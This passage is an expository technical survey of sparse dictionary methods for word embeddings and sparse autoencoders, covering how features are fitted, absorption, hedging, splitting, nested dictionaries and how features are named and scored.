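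A dictionary with three directions, east (1, 0), north (0, 1) and diagonal (0.6, 0.8), shows how the penalty works. The vector (3, 4) is five times diagonal. With λ at 0.5, the best solution gives diagonal a strength of 4.5 and the other two zero, so the rebuilt vector is (2.7, 3.6), which is slightly too short. The penalty reduces correct strengths as well as incorrect ones, and it removes a feature if its contribution is small enough. k-SVD with k set to 1 would return the full strength of 5.

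Zhang and colleagues found the strengths with FISTA, an iterative algorithm. Each round first computes the part of the word's vector that the current sum has not rebuilt. The algorithm then raises the strength of every direction that points the same way as this remainder, lowers all strengths by a small fixed amount, and replaces any negative result with zero. To speed up the search, it also moves the strengths partway further along their recent changes. In the example, with all strengths starting at zero and a step size of one half, the first two rounds go as follows.

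| Round | East | North | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.725 | 2.30 |
| Final solution | 0 | 0 | 4.50 |

At first, all three features are active because (3, 4) points partly along each of them. Diagonal then gradually takes over the part of the vector that east and north had been reconstructing. For each batch of 100 words, Zhang and colleagues ran up to 500 rounds, then adjusted the directions once to reduce the error. The whole fit took two to three hours on one graphics card.

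Forbidding negative strengths changes which features the dictionary contains. If "queen" lies two units along some direction after centring and "king" lies two units the opposite way, a method that allows negative strengths can describe both with a single feature, using strengths of 2 and −2. A method that forbids them needs two features that point in opposite directions, but each feature then has a single word list that a person can name. The "female" feature of Zhang and colleagues, for instance, has zero strength on the male words they plotted. Precision is also easier to calculate, because negative strengths would partly cancel out in the total. Two features with positive strengths can still offset each other within a word if their directions oppose, but the penalty discourages this.

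The finished dictionary had several features with similar meanings, so Zhang and colleagues sorted them into groups. They measured how strongly each pair of features was active on the same words, kept only the strongest links, and looked for tightly connected clusters. One group contains several features for the past tense. Each feature in such a group may have high precision but low coverage, and scoring the features only one by one would miss that the group as a whole may have much better coverage.

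### SPINE

SPINE, the autoencoder of Subramanian and colleagues, calculates the strengths directly from the word's vector x instead of solving for them:

z = cap(xW + b)
x̃ = zV + c

The matrix W and the offsets b form the encoder, which produces a list z of 1,000 strengths. The function "cap" turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. The rows of V are the directions of the features, and x̃ is the rebuilt vector. Training adjusts W, V, b and c together by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce a measure of error called the loss. Subramanian and colleagues also added random noise to the inputs during training, which made the strengths 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction error.

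The loss is the reconstruction error plus two penalties:

average sparsity = Σ_h max(0, ρ_h − 0.15)²
partial sparsity = average over words of Σ_h z_h(1 − z_h)

Here z_h is the strength of feature h on a word, and ρ_h is its average strength over all the words. The first penalty applies to features whose average is above 0.15. It does not guarantee sparsity on its own, because a feature with a strength of 0.15 on every word would not be penalized. The second penalty is zero only for strengths of exactly 0 or 1. It is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 per word for the feature with a strength of 0.15 everywhere, but zero for a feature with a strength of 1 on 15% of the words and 0 on the rest. With the second penalty added, the strengths were 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec at comparable reconstruction error.

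Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty in place of their own two, but to get similarly coherent word lists they had to make it so large that reconstruction suffered. They point out that L1 depends only on the total strength of the features, not on how it is distributed among them. If each word needs one of two features, the L1 penalty is the same whether one feature handles every word or each handles half. SPINE's average sparsity penalty is lower for the even split.

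SPINE's sparse autoencoder allows many more active features per word than the method of Arora and colleagues. An average strength of 0.15 over 1,000 features allows about 150 fully active features per word, compared with at most five in their work. SPINE also pushes strengths towards 0 or 1, which removes information that is useful for judging purity. In the invented hospital feature, the low strength on "taxi" showed that it was a marginal word. With SPINE, such a word is more likely to be fully in or fully out. The equations also don't fix the lengths of the directions, so a strength of 1 can contribute a longer piece to a word's vector on one feature than on another.

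### Present-day sparse autoencoders

The usual sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a simpler design. In the form that *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) uses, the rebuilt vector is

x̂ = Σ_i f_i(x) d_i + b

Each d_i is a direction of length one, and b is an offset that the autoencoder learns, which does much the same job as centring. The encoder calculates each strength f_i(x) as a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the standard loss:

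‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

Zhang and colleagues minimized this same objective in 2019, apart from the offset and a factor of one half. The two methods obtain the strengths differently, but because their objectives are nearly the same, an SAE with an L1 penalty also tends to make strengths too small.

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) proposes a top-k rule instead. The encoder calculates all the strengths, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. Like k-SVD, this puts a hard cap on the number of active features, and the user sets that number directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. The rule also needs no L1 penalty, which would shrink the surviving strengths towards zero.

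Gao and colleagues list dead features among the obstacles to studying large SAEs. Gradient descent adjusts a feature only through the inputs on which it is active, so a feature that is inactive on every input normally stays that way. Dead features are easier to deal with in an embedding table than in activations, because the table is finite and anyone can check a feature against every word in it. Activations differ from text to text, so a feature that seems dead might still activate on a rare passage.

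### Solving for strengths and estimating them

FISTA and the greedy search in k-SVD fit each word's vector separately, and the coefficient they give a feature depends on which other features are used in the fit. An SAE's encoder instead finds the coefficients in a single calculation, with the same weights for every word. This is much faster, but the coefficients can be wrong even when all the feature directions are right.

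East, north and diagonal show why. An encoder for diagonal should return the right strength when a vector points along diagonal, and zero when it points along east or north. Adding the two coordinates, multiplying by 2.5 and subtracting 12.5 works only for vectors of length 5, where it gives 5 for (3, 4) and 0 for both (5, 0) and (0, 5).

| Word vector | Correct strength of diagonal | Encoder's result |
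|---|---|---|
| (1.8, 2.4) | 3 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 5 |
| (3.6, 4.8) | 6 | 8.5 |

No other weights would solve the problem. To give the correct strength at every length, an encoder can't subtract a constant, and without that constant, any weights that respond to diagonal must also respond to east or north. A solver limited to one feature gets all three rows right. Directions in a 300-number table usually overlap much less than these, so the errors should be smaller, but they don't disappear. In the table above, (1.8, 2.4) would be missing from diagonal's word list, and someone measuring coverage would count this as a gap in the feature, although the encoder causes it. Solving again for the strengths with the same directions would close the gap.

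The encoder also affects how a feature's word list reads. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Michael Pearce explains that the encoder leaves out activity that other features account for better, so a list ranked by activation strength gives a specific meaning. A list ranked by closeness to the feature's direction is broader but may be less pure, especially among the weaker words. He suggests comparing the two lists, because a large difference could be a sign of absorption, as when a narrower feature for doctors activates on "surgeon" in place of a medical one.

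### An autoencoder on a language model's embedding weights

In September 2024, Joseph Miller described an SAE he had trained on the embedding weights of a language model. He kept only tokens that are English words and used 2,000 features, with about six active per token. In his example, "deaf" split into a feature for audio and one for disability. These are two aspects of a single sense, like the "sports" and "award" features of "won".

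About 60% of the variance remained unexplained, and the rebuilt vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the originals. A cosine of 0.7 rules out a good reconstruction, because even at the best-fitting length, a rebuilt vector leaves 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the original's squared length unexplained. If it has the same length as the original, it leaves 2 − 2 × 0.7 = 60%. The two reported figures are therefore consistent, though averages over a whole table needn't follow this single-vector calculation exactly.

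For a typical token in this experiment, the features captured less than half of the vector. "Audio" and "disability" are sensible parts of "deaf", but two well-chosen labels can make an explanation seem more complete than it is. Miller's account is also an informal post, and "deaf" is only one example. The dictionaries of Deng and colleagues left far less of the variance unexplained, so the poor reconstruction here doesn't show that embedding tables in general are hard to describe this way.

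A low error would also need careful interpretation. In another informal LessWrong post, jake_mendel argues that SAEs do fairly well on embedding tables partly because the dataset is so small. The table also has an obvious sparse description, in which each token has its own feature pointing along that token's vector. One active feature then reconstructs each token with no error. Every feature in that dictionary would be perfectly precise, but we would learn nothing from it. A low error is informative only if the dictionary is much smaller than the vocabulary.

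The post proposes an experiment but reports no results. It suggests dropping the encoder and solving for the strengths properly, with more weight on frequent tokens, which should be computationally feasible for such a small dataset. It then suggests repeating this at several stages of the language model's training. If the error shrinks towards zero as training progresses, the unexplained part was probably noise. If it doesn't, the table may contain structure that no sparse sum of directions can express, perhaps groups of tokens arranged in a circle, as the days of the week might be.

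### A dictionary made of words

In all the methods above, someone has to name the features after the fit. Templeton avoided this by making almost every direction the vector of an actual word, so the feature for "nitrogen" has its name before fitting, and fitting only determines the strengths.

To choose the words, Templeton took the 30,000 most frequent ones and removed those that were capitalized, missing from a standard English vocabulary, or not nouns, verbs or adjectives, which left about 11,000. A selection procedure then picked 3,000 of these, one at a time, favouring words similar to many others but different from those already picked.

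In early experiments, grammar was mixed with meaning throughout, because a vector such as the one for "atoms" represents both atoms and being a plural noun. Templeton therefore added 11 grammatical directions. One is the average vector of capitalized words, and another is the average difference between plural nouns and their singulars. Templeton made these directions perpendicular to one another and removed their components from the 3,000 word directions. Half of the word directions lost less than 20% of their length, and none lost more than 50%. To describe a word, Templeton first measured and removed its grammatical components, then used FISTA with an L1 penalty for the rest, allowing negative strengths. At the setting used for most tests, each word had about 20 nonzero strengths.

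The first terms in the resulting equations are easy to interpret, but later ones can be strange. "Carbon" includes 0.79 × nitrogen + 0.3 × fossil + 0.13 × wood, and "wizards" includes 0.65 × magic + 0.41 × witches, plus 0.15 × tech for the computer sense of the word. "Tornado" begins with 0.72 × hurricane + 0.28 × typhoon, but also includes 0.23 × tractor and −0.097 × opium. The ban on negative strengths is meant to prevent terms like the last one, because people wouldn't explain a tornado by its lack of opium.

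A label chosen in advance can also be wrong. Templeton trained a simple program to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and listed the features it relied on most. The first 23 entries made sense, with "dreadful" counting against a film and "fabulous" in its favour, but the next was "shall", as a sign of a positive review. The words with the highest strengths on "shall" were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby". The feature represented a formal, slightly archaic tone that is probably rare in angry internet comments. The label only identifies the vector that supplied the direction, so someone still has to read the feature's word list to find out what it covers.

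Templeton tested the labels by showing people five words, four of them from the top of a feature's list, and asking which one didn't belong. People chose correctly 80% of the time without the label and 84% with it. They chose correctly 77% of the time for features that Templeton learned with the method of Faruqui and colleagues, so fixing the directions in advance did not make the word lists less coherent.

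It also raised reconstruction error only slightly compared with learned directions. Reconstruction error at this level of sparsity can still greatly reduce accuracy on analogy questions such as "man is to king as woman is to what?". The original vectors scored 88%, while vectors rebuilt from about 20 features scored 33% and those rebuilt from about 127 features scored 83%.

The more basic objection is that a word's vector is already a mixture. Using "apple" as a direction would bring in fruit, desserts and telephones. The features that Zhang and colleagues learned seem to differ from any single word. When Zhang and colleagues looked up the nearest word to each of 12 features, the cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.80. The word nearest to the "female" feature was "dowager", whose neighbours include "murderess", "courtier" and "equerry". A dictionary made of words would have to represent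 "female" with "dowager" or a similar word, along with its aristocratic associations. Templeton's grammatical directions avoid this by averaging over many words, but someone has to think of each concept first.

### Classical algorithms against autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE over the classical algorithms in 2023, and most work on activations has followed them. They gave two reasons, which the Stanford AI Lab quotes in a post about a new version of k-SVD. An SAE can handle very large datasets, and they were concerned that iterative methods might be "too strong" and find features in the activations that the language model itself cannot use.

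The Stanford researchers dispute the first reason. They estimate that a straightforward implementation of k-SVD would need over 30 days to learn a dictionary large enough for a language model's internal vectors. Their version, DB-KSVD, needs eight minutes. They compared it with SAEs on SAEBench, a benchmark with six measures that include reconstruction, absorption and how well a short phrase can summarize a feature. They report that DB-KSVD was competitive on all six. They add that both methods may be close to the limit of what is possible, since two such different algorithms perform about equally well.

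Another possible explanation is that both algorithms assume each vector is a sparse sum of directions, so both fail where that assumption is false. The algorithms may also have found different features despite their similar scores. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced DB-KSVD, so it isn't independent, and it used a language model's internal vectors rather than a table of word vectors.

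*User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026) makes a similar comparison on vectors that represent the users of a service, testing SAEs against sparse versions of classical methods such as principal component analysis and k-means clustering. According to the paper, there may be fewer types of behaviour than coordinates, but their directions are still expected to overlap. That overlap alone would prevent principal component analysis from recovering all the directions exactly, because it always returns perpendicular ones. The same would apply to a small dictionary of word features, since the features for "hospital" and "ambulance" are unlikely to be perpendicular.

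The amount of computation, one of the two concerns raised by Bricken and colleagues, matters little for an embedding table. Zhang and colleagues solved for the strengths of their word vectors in an afternoon on 2019 hardware. Bricken and colleagues' other concern, that a method can be too strong, doesn't arise with word2vec or GloVe, where no later layers need to use the features. It does apply to a language model's embedding table, because later layers have to pick a feature out of a token's vector with fairly simple operations. A feature that only an iterative solver can detect may be a real pattern in that table but play no part in how the model works.

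## Setting dictionary size and sparsity

Whichever algorithm you use, you have to choose how many features the dictionary contains and how sparse the strengths should be, using either a cap or a penalty. These two choices largely determine whether a feature covers all countries, everything Chinese, or just the word "China".

### Forty words and two perfect dictionaries

Suppose a vocabulary has ten countries and four kinds of word for each: the country's name, the nationality, the capital and the language. For China these are "China", "Chinese", "Beijing" and "Mandarin", and for Iran "Iran", "Iranian", "Tehran" and "Persian". Each of the 40 words has a vector that is the sum of one direction for its country and one for its kind of word. All 14 directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other.

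A dictionary of parts contains these 14 directions. The vector for "Beijing" is the China direction plus the capital direction, so two features are active, each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary of composites has 40 features, each pointing along one word's vector. "Beijing" then needs only one feature, with a strength of √2 (about 1.41), because its vector is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length one.

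Both dictionaries rebuild every word exactly, but the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths, is lower with the composites, whatever its weight. Each composite also lowers the penalty on its own. Adding a feature for "China" alone lowers that word's penalty from 2 to 1.41 and leaves the penalties of the other 39 words unchanged.

| Dictionary | Features | Active per word | Average L1 penalty per word |
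|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 14 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Parts and six composites | 20 | 1 or 2 | 1.91 |
| Composites | 40 | 1 | 1.41 |

Spare features in a dictionary will therefore tend to become composites. If training draws words in proportion to their frequency, as Zhang and colleagues did, composites for common words reduce the training loss the most.

A dictionary can still separate real word vectors into parts. In the 1,000-feature dictionary of Zhang and colleagues, country names commonly combine a "country" feature with a feature specific to that country. "China" also has a pottery feature, because the training text had no capital letters to distinguish "China" from "china". The dictionary was far smaller than the vocabulary, so it could not include a separate composite feature for every word.

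Even 14 features with two active per word don't determine the feature directions uniquely. You can add any vector to all ten country directions and subtract it from the four kind directions without changing any word's sum. If that vector is an eighth of the sum of the four kind directions, the penalty falls slightly, from 2 to 1.93. The China feature would then contain a little "capital" and "language", but its word list would still be the four words for China.

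### When every word has its own feature

The 40 composites are a small case of the solution that jake_mendel described, in which each token has its own feature and the error is zero. Lexical purity is then perfect, and the L1 penalty for each word equals the length of its vector. No exact reconstruction can have a lower penalty, because the lengths of vectors that add up to the word's vector can't total less than its length.

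A dictionary whose features are the word vectors themselves is just the embedding table. For 50,000 words with 300 numbers each, it contains 15 million numbers, before counting any strengths. A dictionary of 2,000 features contains 600,000 numbers, and recording five features and their strengths for each word adds another 500,000. If this much smaller description rebuilds the vectors well, its features must capture something that many words share.

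Dictionary sizes that are normal for activations can reach this limit of one feature per token on an embedding table. Researchers often train SAEs with about 65,000 features on activations, which is more features than the smallest GPT-2 has tokens. Using eight times as many features as coordinates, as Deng and colleagues did, would give that model 6,144 features, or about one for every eight tokens. But GPT-2 has separate tokens for "season" with and without a capital letter or a leading space, so many of those features could still each represent variants of a single word. Such features would have high lexical purity, and their lists of top tokens would look excellent.

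### Splitting

As a dictionary grows, several narrower features often replace a broad one, a change researchers call splitting. For example, a "country" feature might become one feature for African countries and another for Asian countries.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using the first letters of tokens, because the correct answer is always known. They used SAEs trained on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One SAE with about 16,000 features had separate features for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and with a capital "L". To detect splits, they trained a simple classifier on the most useful feature, then on the two most useful, and so on. They counted a split whenever adding a feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Sparser SAEs had more splits.

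When a concept is split across several features, each feature covers less of it. This does little harm if the features are easy to find, since together they still cover the concept. Chanin and colleagues point out that a separate feature for capital "L" may be more useful for some purposes.

Splitting also occurs in embeddings of whole documents. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill, Wu and colleagues trained SAEs on embeddings of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. They matched each feature in a larger SAE with the most similar feature in a smaller one. Some features were almost identical to their match, others covered part of its topic, and a few had little in common with it.

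O'Neill and colleagues also had one language model name each feature and a second use the name to predict which abstracts would activate it. The median correlation between prediction and activity was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy and 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science. The predictions were better for dictionaries with fewer features and fewer active at once, probably because broad topics are easier to identify. The three SAEs they mainly analysed differ in both settings, so this result doesn't show which setting matters more.

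### Absorption

If one of the six composites in the 20-feature dictionary from the table above is for "China", the "country" feature is inactive on that word, because the composite already supplies the "country" part of the word's vector. This is called absorption. If "China" is the only country name with a composite, the "country" feature has 100% precision and 90% coverage, and you can't see the gap from its word list.

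Chanin and colleagues found a real case in Gemma-2-2B. One feature seemed to be active on tokens starting with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for variants of "short" was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it was about five times as strong, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the token.

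Similar directions could be a coincidence, so they also edited the model. Setting the "short" feature to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than setting any other feature to zero did. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction beforehand, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was getting the first letter from the "short" feature.

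They reproduced the problem with artificial data made from four perpendicular directions. When the four occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered them all. When they made one direction appear only alongside another, as "short" appears only alongside "starts with S", the SAE merged the pair into a single feature and switched off the general feature wherever the specific one was present. As with "China", this reduces the total strength from 2 to 1.41, because one feature of strength 1.41 replaces two of strength 1.

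Absorption became more common as SAEs got larger and sparser, and Chanin and colleagues found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds made by other researchers. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature is clearly responsible.

Solving for the strengths again can close gaps that an SAE's encoder causes, but it doesn't undo absorption. Once the dictionary contains a composite feature for "China", an L1 solver will choose it over its two parts because it incurs a smaller L1 penalty, and k-SVD's greedy search will choose it because it matches the vector better. Only changing the dictionary or the rule for choosing strengths would help.

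### Hedging in small dictionaries

A smaller dictionary has less room for composites, but if it has no room for a concept, part of that concept can end up in the direction of a related feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this problem hedging.

Suppose every word is a country name and a fifth of the countries are islands. Ordinary country names have the vector "country", and islands have "country" plus "island", where the two directions are perpendicular and have length one. The dictionary has room for only one feature. If that feature is exactly "country", the squared error is 0 for ordinary countries and 1 for islands, so the average is 0.20. If the direction also includes about a quarter as much "island" as "country", the average falls to 0.15, because the total error on islands falls by more than the total error on ordinary countries rises.

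Chanin and colleagues trained a one-feature SAE on data with these proportions and got the same mixture, which contained about a quarter as much of the specific direction as of the general one. Raising the L1 penalty didn't help, since the mixed feature is active on the same inputs as the pure one. When two directions occurred together less often than they would by chance, the SAE subtracted some of one from the other.

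| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A general feature is inactive on some of its words | A feature's direction includes part of another concept |
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for low reconstruction error |
| Required relationship | One concept always comes with another | Two concepts are correlated, positively or negatively |
| Becomes worse with | More features | Fewer features |
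| Purity test most likely to detect it | Coverage | Match with a true direction |

The true directions in a real model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old feature had contained part of a concept that now had its own feature, the old feature's direction should move away from that concept. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but was still above zero with 65,536.

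In one case, the single added feature was active on links to stylesheets in web pages. The existing feature that lost the most along the new direction was active on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. This fits the explanation well, though it is only one example.

Dictionaries of word vectors usually have 1,000 or 2,000 features, which would put them in the range where hedging was strongest. The comparison is rough because Gemma-2-2B's activations have more than 2,000 coordinates, while most word vectors have 300.

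### How many features should be active

Researchers usually treat the number of active features as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, since activating more features reduces the error. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that this number has a correct value. If it is too low, the SAE mixes correlated concepts to improve the reconstruction, and if it is too high, the SAE finds other solutions that also mix concepts.

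A low cap does this in the 40-word example. Suppose the dictionary has the right number of features, 14, but only one may be active on each word. If the features are the true parts, "Beijing" can be represented by either the China direction or the capital direction, and each accounts for half of its squared length. If each country's feature instead points along the average of its four words, it accounts for 62.5%, and four features are left over to improve the fit. The average for China consists of the China direction plus a quarter of each kind direction. Its word list, "China, Chinese, Beijing, Mandarin", looks pure, but its match with the true China direction is only 0.89. Allowing two active features removes the advantage of mixing, because the true parts then reconstruct every word exactly.

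Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active features, and they propose a measure for choosing the number. The measure gave the correct number on artificial data, and for language models it indicated the settings at which small sets of features worked best as classifiers. The second result is weaker evidence because nobody knows the correct number for a real model.

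The correct number of active features also depends on which directions count as the true features. For the 40 words, the correct number is two with a dictionary of 14 and one with a dictionary of 40, and the error is zero in both cases. This is the same dispute as the one over indivisible features. As Cui and colleagues point out, training can't control how sparse the true features are.

The first-letter experiments show a similar trade-off between precision and coverage. First-letter features tended to have high precision and low coverage in SAEs with few active features, and low precision and high coverage in SAEs with many. The average F1 score was highest at about 25 to 50 active features in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers and at about 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these as the best settings, because the results varied by letter.

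### The settings of Arora and colleagues

Arora and colleagues had to choose both dictionary size and sparsity for word vectors, and found that a cap of five active features per word worked best. Letting the cap vary, for example with a word's frequency, did no better.

They use vector lengths to explain why a higher cap adds noise. The features that sparse coding chooses for a word tend to point in quite different directions. If they were perpendicular, the squares of their strengths could add up to at most the squared length of the word's vector. For a vector of length one, five equal strengths could each be at most 0.45, and 20 could each be at most 0.22. Among 2,000 random directions with 300 coordinates, the one closest to a random vector of length one typically has a strength of about 0.2 on it, so weak features are hard to distinguish from chance matches.

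This argument is about senses, and few words have more than five common ones. Grammatical features such as "past tense" and "plural" add to the number of features a word needs, so a cap of five may be too low for a dictionary meant to include grammar. The results on low caps suggest that grammar would then get mixed into the other features.

To choose the number of features, Arora and colleagues ran the algorithm several times from different random starting points. With about 2,000 features, a large share of the features from one run closely matched features from another. When they combined two dictionaries and merged the duplicates, the result was about the size of one dictionary. They then discarded the roughly 100 meaningless features.

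Overlap between runs is a sensible test because a direction that depends on the random start probably doesn't reflect the structure of the embedding table. But composites can also recur across runs. For the 40 words, every run that found the best solution with one active feature per word would produce the same dictionary of 40 composites.

The right size also depends on the purpose. When Arora and colleagues tested whether their method could pick out a word's senses from a list, they found 2,000 atoms too coarse, because ordinary dictionaries distinguish far more senses than that. They used the word's own vector along with its atoms instead of enlarging the learned dictionary.

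### How far this applies to embedding tables

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption and hedging on artificial data and on activations, but neither mechanism depends on context. Absorption requires pressure for sparsity and a concept that always comes with a broader one, as "China" comes with "country". Hedging requires correlated concepts and too few features. Word vectors meet both conditions, so their dictionaries probably have at least one of these problems. It is harder to predict how common the problems are, and the rates for Gemma-2-2B are a poor guide. Activations for "China" vary from text to text, whereas an embedding table has one vector per word, so a composite feature for "China" can fit its target exactly.

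Absorption is easy to look for in a table. A researcher can take a complete list of country names, note which ones the "country" feature misses, and check whether a feature active on those names points partly in the "country" direction. In the invented example, the composite for "China" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "country". This similarity narrows the search but doesn't prove absorption, since related features often have similar directions.

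### Grouping features after the fit

One way to live with splitting is to score related features as a group. To form their groups, Zhang and colleagues calculated a link between each pair of features i and j:

link = Σ_w f_w α_wi α_wj / (σ_i σ_j), where σ_i = √(Σ_w f_w α_wi²)

Here f_w is the frequency of word w and α_wi is the strength of feature i on it. The link is 1 if the two features' strengths are always in the same proportion and 0 if they are never active on the same word. They used spectral clustering to find groups among the strongest links.

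Zhang and colleagues tested the groups on analogy questions. For the question about "man", "king" and "woman", the usual method calculates king − man + woman and picks the nearest word. They added the condition that the answer must be more strongly active on the relevant group, here "female", than the words in the opposite category.

| Word vectors | Correct by the usual method | Correct with feature groups |
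|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 72.7% | 78.0% |
| word2vec, skip-gram version | 72.7% | 76.6% |
| word2vec, CBOW version | 72.6% | 75.6% |
| fastText | 74.4% | 75.9% |

Accuracy fell in three of the 56 combinations of vectors and question type. Zhang and colleagues think this is most likely because the clustering failed to put the right features together. The new method also requires information that the usual method doesn't have, about which group matters for each type of question, and this may contribute to the improvement. They don't report results for single features, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the grouping.

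O'Neill and colleagues built "feature families", which are also hierarchical. Each family has a general "parent" feature and narrower features below it. To find the families, they started with features whose activity a language model could predict well from their names. They linked two features if they were often active on the same documents, kept the strongest links that formed a tree, and pointed each link from the more common feature to the rarer one.

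The typical family had five to seven features. Given one description of the whole family, a language model could predict the family's activity with a median F1 of 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the dataset and settings. But only 23% to 41% of the features belonged to a family that scored well. Families were also less useful than single features for steering a literature search. Reducing a family's weight worked better than asking a language model to rewrite the query, but increasing the weight did not.

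Both methods miss absorption because they link only features that are active together. In the example, "country" is inactive wherever the "China" composite is active, so their link is zero. Grouping features by similarity of direction could connect them, but it might also include features that are merely related.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, address absorption during training. The features have a fixed order, and the SAE must rebuild each vector several times, using only the first few features, then a larger number, and finally all of them. The loss is the sum over these levels:

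Σ_m (‖x − x̂_m‖² + λ S_m)

x̂_m is the vector rebuilt from the first m features, and S_m is the sparsity penalty on those features.

For the 40 words, suppose the inner level has the 14 parts and the full dictionary adds 26 composites, including one for "China". With λ at 0.1, an ordinary SAE's loss for "China" is 0.20 with the two parts and 0.14 with the composite, so training favors the composite. In the nested version, the loss with the parts is 0.20 at each level, or 0.40 in total. With the composite, the loss is 0.14 at the outer level, but the inner level can't use the composite and fails to rebuild "China" at all, which adds the vector's full squared length of 2. The total is 2.14, so training now favors the parts. These figures ignore the slight shrinkage of strengths that the penalty causes.

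*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests this on artificial data with general and specific directions. An ordinary SAE switched off the general feature when a specific one was active, and the nested SAE avoided this. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nested SAEs also had much less absorption and splitting than other designs on the SAEBench tests for Gemma-2-2B, with competitive reconstruction. Nested SAEs need extra computation for the additional reconstructions, and another training run may not find the same features. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies the method to vectors that a recommender system derives from people's behaviour.

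Hedging, the mixing of correlated concepts in one feature, is a more serious drawback. The inner levels are in effect small SAEs, so Chanin and colleagues expected them to hedge, and their experiments on artificial data confirmed this. In the example, an inner level of eight features could not hold all 14 parts, and setting its size to 14 would require knowing the number of parts in advance.

Chanin and colleagues propose giving the levels different weights. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general feature's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the right weights should make the two errors roughly cancel. On artificial data with one general and three specific directions, giving the inner level a quarter of the outer level's weight produced almost perfect features.

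For Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 features. Giving each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one produced the best results on several measures, including splitting and classification with few features. This did better than both an ordinary SAE and a nested one with equal weights, and absorption stayed low. But the best weights differed between two tests of removing a concept, and Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain why. They also show that one weight per level can't always balance the errors for every feature, because some general concepts need more correction than others.

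## Scoring features with people, word lists and language models

After a dictionary is fitted, someone has to work out what each feature covers. Reading the word list and naming the feature takes a minute. Slower methods test whether that judgement agrees with other people's judgements, a list of categories or a language model's output.

### Naming

Zhang and colleagues named each feature from the top 20% of its frequency-weighted strength, without seeing the other 80%. In the invented hospital feature, the ten strengths add up to 50, so the cutoff is 10. If all its words were equally common, the strengths of "hospital" and "nurse" alone would add up to more than that. Real features have longer word lists, but the rule still leaves out the weakest words.

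Readers can reasonably give the same list different names. Zhang and colleagues' "national" list has about 80 words, mostly adjectives such as "croatian" and "norwegian", but it also contains "african", "hispanic", "muslim" and "jewish". The name "adjectives for groups of people" would cover all of these words. The feature's precision therefore depends partly on which name the reader chooses.

A reader who already has a name in mind can also find a reason why almost any word belongs under it. The "mobile&IT" list has about 130 words, including "barnes", "steve" and "ipo". "Barnes" probably comes from Barnes & Noble, the bookseller behind the Nook e-reader, and "steve" from Steve Jobs. "Ipo" is harder to explain, though a reader could link it to technology companies, which often sell shares. Zhang and colleagues consider naming less subjective for grammatical features. That seems right, since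 readers rarely disagree about whether a word is a superlative.

They couldn't name a little under 10% of the features, but they suspect that some of these would make sense with more effort. The figure therefore depends on how much effort the reader makes as well as on the dictionary. Their procedure also doesn't have a second person name the same features independently.

A feature's name is more convincing if we can use it to predict how the feature behaves. Zhang and colleagues' "profession" feature was strong on "entertainer", "poet" and "lawyer" but zero or very weak on "entertain", "poem" and "law". They also added four times a feature's direction to a word's vector and looked up the nearest word. "Hospital" plus the "vehicle" feature gave "ambulance", and "kindle" minus the "book" feature gave "ipad". But "unwise" plus the "negative prefix" feature gave "prudent", which few people would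 have predicted from the name. They list eight such sums but give no success rate, so these are only illustrations.

### Word intrusion

In *Word Equations*, Templeton asked which of five words didn't belong. The question comes from the word intrusion test, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009 for topic models, programs that find groups of related words in a collection of texts. The odd word, called the intruder, should be obvious if the other words share a concept.

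Subramanian and colleagues used this test to evaluate SPINE, their sparse autoencoder. Each question had a feature's four strongest words and one intruder. They drew the intruder at random from words that ranked in the bottom half for that feature and in the top tenth for some other feature. The second condition presumably stops people from spotting the intruder just because it is obscure.

Subramanian and colleagues compared SPINE with the original vectors and with the sparse vectors of Faruqui and colleagues, sampling 300 of the 1,000 features in each sparse dictionary. Three online workers answered each question. The researchers took the majority choice as the answer, and picked one of the three choices at random when all three workers disagreed.

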